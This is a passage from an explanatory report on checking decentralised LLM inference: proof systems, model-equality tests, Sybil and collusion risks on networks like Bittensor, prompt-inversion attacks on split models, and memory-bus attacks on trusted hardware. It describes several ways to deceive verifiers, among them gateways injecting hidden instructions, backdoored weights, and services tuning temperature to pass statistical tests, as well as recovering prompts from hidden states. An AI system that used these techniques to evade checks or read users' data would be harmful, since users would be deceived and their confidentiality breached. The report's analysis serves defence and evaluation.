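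The checker doesn't need to see the weights, so this method can also work for closed models. A user could confirm that a company served the same closed model on Monday and on Friday, but couldn't tell from the proof whether the company had published the fingerprint of its best model or of a cheaper one.

The proofs are slow because they handle simple arithmetic most easily, and some of a model's operations are hard to express that way. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that the zkLLM system took about 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Ordinary inference took less than a tenth of a second per token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

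Multiplying times like these by the number of tokens in an answer gives very long totals, such as Karvonen and colleagues' estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM. But both this estimate and Lee and colleagues' 15 minutes per token assume a separate proof for every token.

The single-pass shortcut should help here too. The operator could finish the summary first, then prove one pass over the contract and summary together. If they came to 2,048 tokens or fewer, zkLLM might need about 15 minutes, plus the time to prove how the server picked each token. That is still far too slow for everyday use, since the model could write the summary in under 20 seconds. But it might be acceptable for a rare dispute, which would make the first version of VeriLLM more practical than the 18-day figure suggests.

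*NanoZK* makes a separate proof for each layer, which should let several machines work on the proofs at the same time. It also avoids a *trusted setup*, a step in which someone creates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. But its security depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

The table compares the methods. All the costs are for checking one answer, on top of producing it, except where it says otherwise.

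| Method | How it works | Reported cost | Reported errors | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VeriLLM*, version 4 | Several checkers run one pass and vote | About 1% of inference per checker, plus blockchain fees | Missed 0.15% of cheating; flagged 1.9% of honest work | Most of the network's nodes |
| Ong and colleagues' TOPLOC | A checker runs one pass and compares the 128 largest values | One pass, plus 258 bytes per 32 tokens | None in their own tests | The checker; also the operator, about which model wrote the text |
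| Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR | A checker runs one pass and replays the random draws | One pass | Very few for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens; smaller changes take thousands | The checker |
| *Verde* | A second server repeats the job; a referee settles any dispute | Two to ten times the cost of one run, in total | None from rounding, on supported hardware | One of the servers, and the referee |
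| Zero-knowledge proof with zkLLM | The operator proves the calculation | About 15 minutes per pass for 13 billion weights | Practically none, if the software is correct | Nobody else |

Token-DiFR looks like the best everyday choice for an open network of home computers. It takes little compute, allows for different graphics cards, and makes it hard to pass off text from a smaller model. But the network must still decide who runs the checks, because even a good statistical test is useless if the checkers are the operator's friends.

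### What customers can test for themselves

A customer who buys inference through a router may get only text, with no fingerprints, seeds or committee. If the model is open-weight, the customer can still compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), compares two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from the trusted copy. A simple measure of how alike two answers are is the number of positions at which their characters match. The test then calculates

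average similarity within the trusted pile + average similarity within the service's pile − 2 × average similarity between the piles.

If both piles come from the same model, answers from different piles should be about as similar as answers from the same pile, so the result should be close to zero. A result further from zero than chance can explain means the service is running something different.

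The other test, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), takes one answer from the service for each prompt and typically 100 from the trusted copy. It ranks the service's answer among the trusted copy's answers by how likely the trusted copy was to produce each one. If the models are the same, every rank should come up equally often, but an altered model's answers will tend to land in some ranks more than others. They found that this test couldn't reliably distinguish a model with 8-bit weights from the original.

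A dishonest service can also adjust its answers to look normal on average. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this against a simpler test, which uses the trusted copy to measure how probable the service's answers are. Rounding the weights to 4 bits makes the answers slightly less probable, and lowering the temperature makes them more probable. At a temperature of 0.89, the two effects cancelled out and the test did hardly better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the change because it examines individual choices.

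At temperature zero, a customer can use Token-DiFR without a seed, since the server should always pick the most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens.

Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's looked like those of an 8-bit version, as each service advertised. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Karvonen and colleagues looked into Cerebras and DeepInfra and found that both were using an older template (the hidden text a service wraps around the user's message), which probably explains much of the difference.

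They give no explanation for Hyperbolic, the company behind Proof of Sampling. They warn that a high score shows only that a service has a different set-up, not that its answers are worse. It doesn't show that anyone cheated, either. The results are a year old.

Honest mistakes may be the most common problem that such tests find. Karvonen and colleagues mention a check of companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they used external tools. Anthropic took weeks to find a bug in its own service that sometimes stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and led it to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Routine checks against a reference copy might have found the bug sooner, and companies have good reason to run them on their own services.

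A service could cheat on tests at temperature zero by running the full model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else. To test ordinary requests properly, customers need services to accept seeds and publish how they choose tokens. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a standard procedure, which would add very little computing time because choosing tokens takes up only a small part of it.

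None of these tests works for a closed model, because the customer has no trusted copy to compare it with. The customer must instead rely on the company's reputation, an auditor with access to its systems, or attestation from protected hardware.

### A correct run of the wrong thing

If the contract summary passes Token-DiFR, the user has good evidence that the requested model, with the agreed settings, would produce this summary from the prompt the checker used.

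The prompt that the worker and the checker receive may not be the one the user sent. Ong and colleagues list hidden instructions among the ways a provider could tamper with a service. A gateway could add an instruction to play down the employer's obligations before passing the contract to the worker and the checker. Both would run the model correctly, and their results would match. The user can detect this by comparing the fingerprint of the prompt in the job record with a fingerprint of the original prompt made on their own computer.

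The weights could also be flawed. If someone had trained the model to misread non-compete clauses in a particular employer's contracts, the trusted copy would misread them in the same way. A matching fingerprint would show only that the worker had loaded the flawed file.

Far more often, the model will make a mistake. It might leave out the notice period because the contract mentions it only in an appendix. Ten honest checkers running the same model would approve that summary, because the model did produce it. To find the omission, the user would have to read the contract, or ask a lawyer or a different model to look at it.

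## Are the nodes really independent of one another?

A false summary of the employment contract will pass any of these checks if one person owns the gaming PC that wrote it and the three PCs that checked it. The user sees four cryptographic keys and can't tell from them whether they belong to one person or four.

### One owner with many names

Douceur named this kind of deception in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that a large network can't reliably prevent it without a trusted authority that vouches for each member's identity. A network without one can test newcomers itself or let existing members vouch for them, but neither method prevents the deception completely.

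A network can require each newcomer to pass a test that one machine could not pass under two names at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. But members' machines differ in power, so if the weakest acceptable PC can pass, an owner with eight times its computing power can pass under eight names.

Timing is a bigger problem, because if newcomers take the test on the day they join, one machine can take it repeatedly under new names. To prevent this, the network must test everyone at the same moment, and no machine can do paid work during the test. The network could instead make each member store a large amount of data and keep asking for random pieces of it. This catches a machine that reuses its disk for several names, but the data takes up most of the disk.

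Vouching makes matters worse, because if a newcomer needs three vouches, three colluding members can admit as many false names as they like. Even one weak machine can get many false names accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. In a network of 300 honest members, it could pass a test for one group of three under one name, then for the next group under another, and end up with 100 accepted names.

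*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* categorised 90 papers that mention the problem and found no general solution. Networks can still make false identities harder to create, but each method has drawbacks.

**Stake.** If each node requires a deposit, the number of false names an owner can run depends on their money, because they can't lock up the same dollar in two deposits at once. A GPU, by contrast, can pass the same test for two names, one after the other. To control 30% of a network that has 1,000 honest nodes, an attacker must add 429. With the $1.50 deposit from the Proof of Sampling example, that costs less than $650. With a $1,000 deposit it costs $429,000, but a deposit that large would keep out many people with gaming PCs. An attacker who isn't caught also gets the deposits back.

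A network can instead count votes by stake. False names then bring no advantage, because $429,000 carries the same weight in one wallet as it does split across 429. But this gives the richest members the most votes.

**Hardware identity.** Some chips contain a unique key that the manufacturer has certified. A network that admits each key only once can stop one machine from posing as 100. This gives the manufacturer a say in who may join, and excludes machines without such a chip. The key shows that two nodes are different chips, but not that they have different owners, so a company with 500 such servers could still join as 500 nodes.

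The most direct way to find out who owns the nodes is to check passports or company records before admitting an operator, though a determined cheat could register companies in relatives' names. A network that does this is no longer open, and it holds a list of operators that would help a government that wanted to pressure them one by one.

A network may depend on an authority without its designers noticing. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that oversees how addresses are allocated. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave.

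### How often one owner controls the committee

Suppose one person controls 30% of the nodes in a large network, under any number of names, and one of those nodes returns a false contract summary. If the network picks three checkers at random, that person owns exactly two of them with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%, and all three with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. The person therefore has a 21.6% chance of controlling a majority of the checkers.

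| Checkers | Majority, if the cheat owns 30% | Every seat, if the cheat owns 30% | Majority, if the cheat owns 60% | Every seat, if the cheat owns 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 2.7% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 0.24% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 2.6% | about 1 in 100 billion | 82.6% | 0.002% |

If the committee decides by majority vote, two extra checkers barely help. A committee of 21 is much safer but costs seven times as much as a committee of three. If the cheat owns 60% of the nodes, larger committees are worse, because they are more likely to have a dishonest majority. A network that relies on votes therefore needs an honest majority overall and committees large enough to reflect it.

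If one honest checker is enough to expose a false answer, a cheat must control every checker to avoid being caught. Using five checkers reduces that risk to 0.24%, and using 21 would protect users even if most nodes were hostile.

However, the honest checker must be able to prove that an answer is wrong, for example to a referee, as in Verde. If an unsupported complaint could block an answer, the attacker could block honest answers too. An attacker with 30% of the nodes would own at least one of five checkers 83% of the time.

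The second vote in *VeriLLM* does little against a committee controlled by a dishonest worker's accomplices, because once they approve a false summary, the worker has no reason to request another vote. *VeriLLM* argues that the possibility of a second vote makes honest voting the only stable choice for self-interested checkers. This protection is weaker when the checkers and the worker share an owner, because the owner cares about their combined gain, including whatever the false summary is worth.

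All these figures assume a random draw. If an accomplice chooses the checkers, a cheat needs only three nodes to fill a committee of three, whatever the size of the network. Letting someone repeat the draw until they like the result is almost as bad. A cheat with 30% of the nodes would need about five draws on average to get a majority of the three seats, and 37 to get all of them. VeriLLM's provable draws guard against this because each one is tied to a fingerprint of the request.

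Even if checkers are drawn at random, an attacker can gain a majority by concentrating nodes in the group they are drawn from. VeriLLM draws the checkers for each slice of a model from the nodes that hold that slice. In a network of 1,000 nodes split by slice into 20 groups of 50, someone with 30 nodes would own only 3% of the network. If they could put all 30 in one group, they would own 60% of that group and have a majority on a three-node committee about 65% of the time. Assigning slices to new nodes at random would make this harder.

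### Why a chain is different

A chain of slices needs every node to behave correctly. If 10% of nodes are hostile and a request passes through eight nodes, the chance that none of them is hostile is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so about 57% of requests pass through at least one hostile node.

The same arithmetic applies to breakdowns. If each node is up 99% of the time, all eight are up together only 0.99⁸ = 92% of the time. Without spare nodes, the service would be down for nearly two hours a day.

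In a chain of nodes without spares, independent ownership makes a request more likely to reach a hostile node, and independent failures reduce uptime. If one owner ran all eight nodes for a request, and 10% of owners were hostile, only 10% of requests would reach a hostile node, although the hostile owner would then control the whole calculation. If each node were up 99% of the time, eight nodes that always failed together would give 99% uptime, compared with 92% if they failed independently. Independence is valuable among checkers and spares, where one good machine can make up for a bad one.

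Checking each slice reduces the danger. Suppose every slice has one serving node and three checkers. A false result gets through if the same party owns the server and at least two of the checkers. A party with 10% of the nodes has a 10% chance of owning the server and a 2.8% chance of owning enough checkers, so it could get a false result through at a given slice 0.28% of the time, and at one or more of the eight slices in about 2.2% of requests. A party with 30% of the nodes could do so in 41% of requests, compared with 6.5% if a single worker ran the whole model with three checkers.

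### Deals between separate owners

Even if every node were proven to have a different owner, the owners could still collude. If a false contract summary is worth $1,000 to a worker and each of three checkers has only $1.50 at stake, the worker can easily afford to bribe two of them. Hiding the checkers' identities until they have submitted sealed votes makes bribery harder, because the worker doesn't know whom to pay.

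A router can also collude with a node. It may decide who gets the job, who checks it and which messages arrive. VeriLLM assumes that its scheduler might alter messages, censor them or try to bias the assignments. It requires the scheduler to post a deposit and sign everything it forwards, so outsiders can trace an alteration. But a signature can't force the scheduler to deliver a message, and an honest checker has no effect if its complaint never arrives.

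Lin and Zhang's BeeNet has a simpler version of the problem, because one operator may at first be both gateway and auditor. On an ordinary router such as OpenRouter, no committee checks the answer, so a router could secretly favour a friend's machines without having to corrupt any checkers.

Checkers can also make a committee less reliable without meaning to deceive the user, by copying one another. If four of five checkers copy the fifth, the fifth alone decides the verdict. Someone with 30% of the nodes then controls the verdict 30% of the time, compared with 16.3% if all five work independently. The best evidence about copying comes from Bittensor.

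### How Bittensor turns scores into money

By March 2026 Bittensor had 128 active *subnets*, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Each is a small market for one kind of AI work, such as inference or image generation, with up to 256 participants. *Miners* do the work and *validators* score it. Of a subnet's new tokens, 41% go to its miners, 41% to its validators and 18% to its owner.

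The scoring rule, Yuma Consensus, gives validators influence in proportion to their stake, including money that other people have delegated to them. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake, and lowers any higher scores to that level. If validators with 60%, 30% and 10% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the largest validator alone limits the miner's score to 0.2, because only 40% of the stake supports anything higher.

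Validators earn more when they have more stake and when their scores agree with the consensus. This discourages a validator from inflating a friend's score, but it can also cost an honest validator money for noticing something the others missed.

### Who holds the stake

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets active at the time. The records run from March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

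In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets together held a 51% majority. When Lui and Sun repeated the calculation for individual days, weeks and months, 1% to 2% of wallets typically held that majority. In a subnet with 256 participants, that is about three to five of them.

Some of these percentages make Bittensor look more unequal than it is, because they include miners, many of whom have almost no stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. A validator's wallet may also hold money from thousands of delegators, although the validator still decides the scores. One person may own several wallets, in which case even fewer people would need to collude.

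Among miners, rewards followed staked money more closely than validators' scores. The correlation between stake and reward was usually 0.5 to 0.8, while the correlation between "trust" and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.) Lui and Sun use trust as their measure of performance, but it comes from the validators' scores, so it shows whether validators approved of a miner's work rather than how good the work was.

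One proposed cap would ignore any stake above the amount held by the wallet at the 88th percentile. In a simulation, a coalition would then need about 20% of wallets to hold a majority. But a rich holder could split their stake among many wallets, each below the cap (a Sybil attack). The limited number of places in a subnet would slow this down but might not stop it.

They also tested formulas that give large stakes less than proportional weight, but these have the same weakness. If votes depend on the square root of stake, 100 tokens in one wallet count as 10 votes, while the same tokens split evenly across 100 wallets count as 100. These formulas help only if the network can identify which wallets belong to the same owner.

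Both researchers work at FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI, so they may have had a commercial reason to criticise a larger project. Their data end the day before a major upgrade, Dynamic TAO, changed how Bittensor values its subnets. They expected the upgrade to materially affect decentralisation, and the number of subnets has since doubled. The figures are good evidence that a handful of decision-makers can control a network with thousands of wallets, but they may not describe Bittensor today.

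### When copying pays better than checking

Validators' scores on Bittensor used to be public as soon as they were submitted. Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, acknowledged in its working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that some validators had stopped evaluating miners and were copying other validators' scores.

Copiers could earn more than the validators they copied. Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that an honest validator sometimes disagrees with the others, while a copier can simply submit the consensus. The copier gets a nearly perfect agreement score and saves the cost of evaluation.

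Some validators copied weights to get established, not just to avoid work. Taostats' *Weight Copying* points out that miners on some subnets ignored requests from validators with little stake. A new validator couldn't evaluate miners who refused to answer, and it couldn't attract stake without good results.

Copying gave the validators who still did their own evaluations more power over the result. *Weight Copying in Bittensor*, an undated community post by Mentat Minds, warns that this makes the consensus easier to skew, because there are fewer independent opinions to outweigh one working validator with unusual scores. The post argues that the network should change the incentives rather than shame copiers.

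Opentensor responded to score copying with *commit-reveal*. Validators submit sealed scores that the network opens later, so copiers can only use old scores. Opentensor tested this on historical data from 30 subnets, adding a simulated copier with 5% of the stake in each and trying delays of up to 22.8 hours before the scores were opened.

In 20 subnets, a long enough delay made the copier earn less per token than the median validator, but no delay did so in the other ten. On most of the 20, delays beyond six hours made little further difference. Longer delays also make the network slower to recognise good new miners.

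Even in the 20 successful cases, copying earned more than delegating stake to an honest validator, the obvious alternative for an owner who doesn't want to evaluate miners. Validators kept 18% of the earnings by default, so an owner who delegated would receive 82% of what the validator earned per token. The copier's earnings stayed above 82% of the median in all 30 subnets, so Opentensor expected copiers to remain.

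Bittensor has since changed commit-reveal several times. Validators now encrypt their scores, which are decrypted automatically after a set period. According to the 3 August 2026 version of *The Weight Copying Problem*, this makes copying unprofitable only if miners' rankings change while the scores are encrypted. If rankings barely change, the old scores are still accurate and "nothing can prevent weight copying", although the same page mentions a separate tool for removing copiers where rankings change slowly. It leaves subnet owners to switch on commit-reveal and choose a suitable delay.

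TrustedStake, a firm that manages other people's stake, called the remaining gap between copiers' and non-copiers' returns "negligible" in TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. It credited the new rules and its own system for choosing validators, which it was promoting. Even if the gap is negligible, validators still have an incentive to copy because copying saves them the cost of evaluation.

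### Three keys above thousands of wallets

Validators' votes decide how a subnet pays its miners, but whoever controls Bittensor's software can change how the votes work. In July 2026, Bittensor's *Governance* still said that this power lay with a "Triumvirate" of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that members had no way to vote on the blockchain.

Covenant AI, which ran three prominent subnets, left the network in April in a public dispute over this arrangement. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate, making changes whenever he liked, and suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets.

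In his first posts, Steeves said Bittensor would invent a form of subnet ownership that depended on how long a team locked up its tokens. He did not address the accusations. Bittensor's documentation confirms that three keys had exceptional power, but not that Steeves controlled them.

A small group also produces the blockchain's blocks. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reported in February that the foundation planned to start spreading this work among more organisations within six months. In August, Bittensor's *Chain consensus* still described a "permissioned set of validator authorities" and listed the change as planned. If more than a third of the authorities' voting weight went offline, the chain could not finalise new blocks, no matter how many miners were running.

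Governance may be changing faster. On 11 June, Taostats' *Governance* described a proposal to move decisions onto the blockchain, but the code was unfinished. A later guide from Learn Bittensor describes a system in which the Triumvirate is only the first stage of a referendum. Another stage includes a group of 16 members, chosen every 60 days by average stake. It is unclear whether this system is in use. If it is, it takes direct control away from the three keys but gives the largest stakeholders a formal role in changing the rules as well as setting the scores.

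### Failures that need no conspiracy

Nodes with honest, unrelated owners can still fail together if they depend on the same thing, such as shared code. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz reported in *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* that Opentensor had transferred nine core code repositories to a single organisation, Latent 11. A mistake in one of those repositories could affect many nodes at once if their operators installed an update containing it.

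Covenant's departure exposed a financial dependency among holders of TAO deposits. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and BlockEden.xyz reports that Covenant sold about 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million. Every deposit held in TAO lost about 16% of its dollar value in those two hours, including those of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Operators may also rent their machines from the same cloud company. Suppose a network keeps two nodes for each slice, each up 99% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. If half of each node's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. A user who sees two operators might reasonably think one is a backup for the other.

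A shared router can have the same effect, as Phala's disconnection from OpenRouter showed. In VeriLLM, the scheduler passes the intermediate values from each slice to the next, so the chain stops if the scheduler does. Operators with protected hardware may share a chip maker, so one stolen signing key could affect many of them at once.

Many operators also use the same program to run their models. A flaw in a popular program, such as SGLang, affects every node running the vulnerable version. A checker that uses the same program as the server may repeat the server's mistake and approve the result.

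Using different programs and chips would reduce this risk, but their rounding differences would make checking harder. The machines in each VeriLLM group have identical settings, so a fault in those settings would affect the server, its checkers and any spare nodes in the group.

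## Can the owners of the machines read the prompts?

Extra checkers make a false answer easier to catch, but they give more people a chance to read the employment contract. The owner of an ordinary machine that holds the whole model can read both the contract and the summary, because they control the memory the text passes through.

Keeping a copy takes almost no disk space. A 5,000-word contract is about 30 kilobytes, so a one-terabyte disk can hold 33 million of them. A worker could archive customers' documents for a year and still pass Token-DiFR every day.

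Every middleman that passes on a routed request can also see the full prompt and answer, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news guide. A privacy setting such as zero data retention binds only the company that receives the request. OpenRouter is now checking network paths to find out whether its providers forward requests to third parties, which suggests that it did not know for certain who was reading them.

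The same guide describes a resale marketplace in which the cheapest seller gets each request. A seller could read and keep customers' prompts just by switching on request logging. Dragos, the security firm that planted fake credentials in prompts, traced sellers who had tried to log in to the researchers' test servers, one after another. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. This shows that some anonymous sellers will read prompts and try to use what they find. However, these sellers were reselling access and may never have run a model themselves, so the case doesn't show how workers on an open network behave.

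### Does splitting the model hide the text?

Most nodes in a sliced network receive only lists of numbers, not words, which seems to offer some protection. Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2022 that the servers with the first layers could recover the text, but a user might still expect the text to be unrecognisable by layer 30 of an 80-layer model.

The size of the messages is one reason to doubt that prompts stay private. For a model as large as GPT-3, Petals sends about 24 kilobytes per token, roughly 12,000 times the two bytes needed to identify one token out of 50,000. The messages must also carry information about the text, because the later layers need it to continue the text. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that different texts almost always produce different values inside a language model. In principle, the values therefore identify the text, so privacy depends on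 how hard it is to recover the text from them.

Several groups of researchers have managed to recover prompts. Some developers of sliced systems had acknowledged this risk without establishing how much of a prompt could leak, so *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) examines the question. It describes how attackers with different resources could reconstruct prompts, including an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries and has no extra data to learn from.

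*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes four attacks on a model's later layers, where the text might seem safest. They recovered sensitive prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, or about 3,000 words. The test prompts included medical conversations and requests for help with code. The paper covers attackers with and without access to the model's weights.

An attacker can recover the text even from the last layer's values. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tests whether the exact tokens can be recovered from those values, which is a stricter test than producing something with a similar meaning. In the kind of model it studies, the values at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so an attacker can work on one position at a time. This is far easier than guessing a long prompt, such as a contract, all at once.

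The owner of the last node can also learn about the prompt from the answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a dishonest participant at the end of the chain who sees a single output and tries to recover the prompt from it. In the employment contract example, the owner hardly needs such a method, because a good summary contains most of what an outsider would want to know.

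The attacking server in *What Does the Server See?* follows the rules and uses only values it is meant to receive, so neither the user nor a checker would notice anything wrong. An attacker who needs the model's weights can usually download them, because sliced networks mostly run open-weight models.

The user could run the model's first few layers on their own computer and send out only the resulting values. *What Does the Server See?* tests this arrangement, and its attack was still "remarkably effective" at reconstructing the input.

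These are laboratory results, and an owner would need skill and computing time to repeat them on thousands of prompts. A partial recovery can still do harm if the secret, unlike a password, doesn't depend on exact wording. For example, a rival employer who recovers "can't work for competitors for two years" has learned about the restriction even if the original prompt worded it differently.

Splitting the model also exposes the text to more people. Suppose a network like VeriLLM's cuts a model into eight slices and gives each slice one serving machine and three checkers. The values for the contract then reach 32 machines. If 10% of machines belong to people who would try to read it, the chance that at least one of the 32 belongs to such a person is 1 − 0.9³² = 97%, compared with 10% for a single worker with the whole model and no checkers. If the share is only 1%, the chance is still 28%.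 VeriLLM's scheduler also stores the values from every slice, so whoever runs it could try to read the contract without controlling any of the 32 machines.

### Disguising the values

The most obvious defence is to add random noise to the values before they leave the user's computer. More noise hides more of the text, but it also makes the answer worse because the later layers have to work with the noisy values. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* tested noise based on *differential privacy*, a mathematical way of limiting how much a result reveals about any one input. The attack still recovered text with a very similar meaning to the prompt, even when there was enough noise to significantly damage the model's answers.

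Another option is to scramble the values in a way that the model can still process, as *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) proposes. The paper cites an attack on an earlier scheme that disguised the table a model uses to turn tokens into numbers. Newer schemes may be more secure, but users should be wary of any that nobody outside the original team has tried to break.

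Users can also disguise the words they send. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes a method in which users send an altered text to the large model, then have a smaller model on their own computer combine the reply with the original. For the contract, the user might change the names, the salary and the dates. But the server can use its own model to guess the original. Even without names, a contract for the head of a small company's only laboratory may identify the employee.

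### Computing on text that stays secret

Cryptographers can give a stronger guarantee. In *secure multi-party computation*, several servers work on the text together, and none of them can read it alone. Suppose one of the values for the contract is 7. The user's computer picks a random number, say 312, sends it to server A, and sends −305 to server B. The two shares add up to 7, but neither server can tell this from its own share. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.)

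If the next step is to multiply by 4, each server multiplies its own share. A gets 1,248 and B gets −1,220, which add up to the correct result, 28. With an open-weight model, both servers have the weights, so they can do much of the work separately in this way.

But other steps require multiplying two secret values together, or checking whether a secret value is above zero. A server can't do either with only its own share, so the two servers have to exchange messages in every layer. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* describes the computing and communication overhead as substantial, and much of the research in this area is about reducing it.

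A rough calculation shows how slow this would be on an open network. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer needs five exchanges (an invented and probably generous figure), and a message takes 100 milliseconds to travel between two homes and back. The delay alone is 80 × 5 × 0.1 = 40 seconds per token, so a 200-token summary would take over two hours. At the speed Petals reached in 2022, the same summary would take about four minutes. Two servers in the same data centre could exchange messages much faster, but they would be more likely to have the same owner.

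The two servers can read the contract by adding their shares together. If one person controls 30% of a network's nodes and the network picks two at random, that person gets both shares 9% of the time. With five servers, the chance of that person getting every share drops to 0.24%, but the servers have to exchange many more messages.

*Homomorphic encryption* avoids this problem. The user encrypts the contract, a single server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the user has the key to the result. However, each operation on encrypted numbers takes far more computation than the same operation on unencrypted ones.

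A compromise is to use protected hardware for only part of the work. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes Talaria, a system that runs the operations involving the user's data inside a protected virtual machine. Its output is exactly the same as the original model's, so the added privacy doesn't make the user's summary worse. The user still has to rely on the chip that protects the virtual machine.

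### When the attacker owns the building

Protected hardware is the only approach here that runs large models at close to normal speed while hiding the contract from the machine's owner. This works if the chip can protect secret data from someone who can open the case.

The processor encrypts the data it stores in the server's memory modules, which are separate parts that plug into the circuit board. An attacker can fit a small device called an *interposer* between the processor and a module. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

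In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail. Their interposer, built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000, let them watch all the memory traffic in a server with DDR5, the type of memory in current machines (The Hacker News, 2025). The traffic was encrypted, but they were able to extract cryptographic keys from patterns in it. The attack affected Intel's SGX and TDX protections and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with the extra safeguard Ciphertext Hiding.

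Some of the stolen keys are used to sign certificates. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that stolen signing keys can also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs. The owner of one opened server could use such a key to certify an ordinary machine, and the user's software would then send the contract to that machine.

Phala had already faced this problem after an earlier attack called WireTap. It warned that forged certificates could pass a network's checks, told its node operators to take their SGX machines out of service, and planned to move to Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's protected GPUs. The researchers behind WireTap then extended their work to DDR5 servers with TEE.fail, an attack that also affects TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

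DDRop, an attack that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, interferes with the server's memory, whereas TEE.fail only observed it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the interposer it uses costs under $200 to build. The attacker must already control the server's software, but needs only brief access to the machine to fit the device.

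DDRop exploits a gap that the chip makers left so that they could protect large amounts of memory. The processor can decrypt the data it reads but can't tell whether it is the latest version. An attacker who stops the memory from storing an update can therefore get the processor to use old data as if it were current.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers used DDRop to read a protected virtual machine's private memory. They also switched a protected virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its contents in readable form, and then restored the original data to hide the attack. They showed these two results only in TDX's default mode. Separately, they overwrote the fingerprint that a virtual machine uses to prove what software it started with, so an attacker's program could pass as a trusted one. DDRop also works against AMD's SEV-SNP and the version of SGX for large servers.

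The chipmakers have long treated such attacks as outside their responsibility. AMD's response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), stated that AMD planned no fix because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Intel (2025) stressed that WireTap and another attack, Battering RAM, require direct access to the hardware.

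This position is reasonable for a chip in a guarded data centre, but it offers no protection from an operator on an open network who keeps the server at home.

Attacks have also become cheaper since Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that their expense made them unlikely. An interposer that costs $200 and works on every job that passes through the server could pay for itself with one valuable contract. Building and using it takes real expertise, but the DDRop team said it was releasing the board designs and code, which will help both other researchers and thieves.

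The danger from DDRop depends on whether the operator owns the server or rents it. Someone who rents a server from a data centre may control its software but can't open the case, so they would need an accomplice on the staff. A network of renters is therefore safer from DDRop than a network of people with servers at home, even though both consist of strangers.

Phala based its response to the DDR5 attack, *Proof-of-Cloud*, on this difference. It is meant to verify where a machine is located as well as what it runs. Phala said it was working with Intel, NEAR AI and another network on a common standard, and planned to cover machines at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Proof-of-Cloud would exclude a server in a spare room, but users would have to rely on the physical security of a few large companies, which the network was supposed to make unnecessary.

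### Two break-ins that never touched the chip

In November 2026, intruders got past the protection at two of the best-known services that use these chips. Neither intruder needed an interposer.

At NEAR AI, the flaw was in SGLang, the model-serving program that runs inside the protected environment. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder used the flaw to run code on one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

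The intruder also got into other parts of NEAR AI's systems. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents that didn't run on protected hardware. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations in its Private Chat product. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced its credentials.

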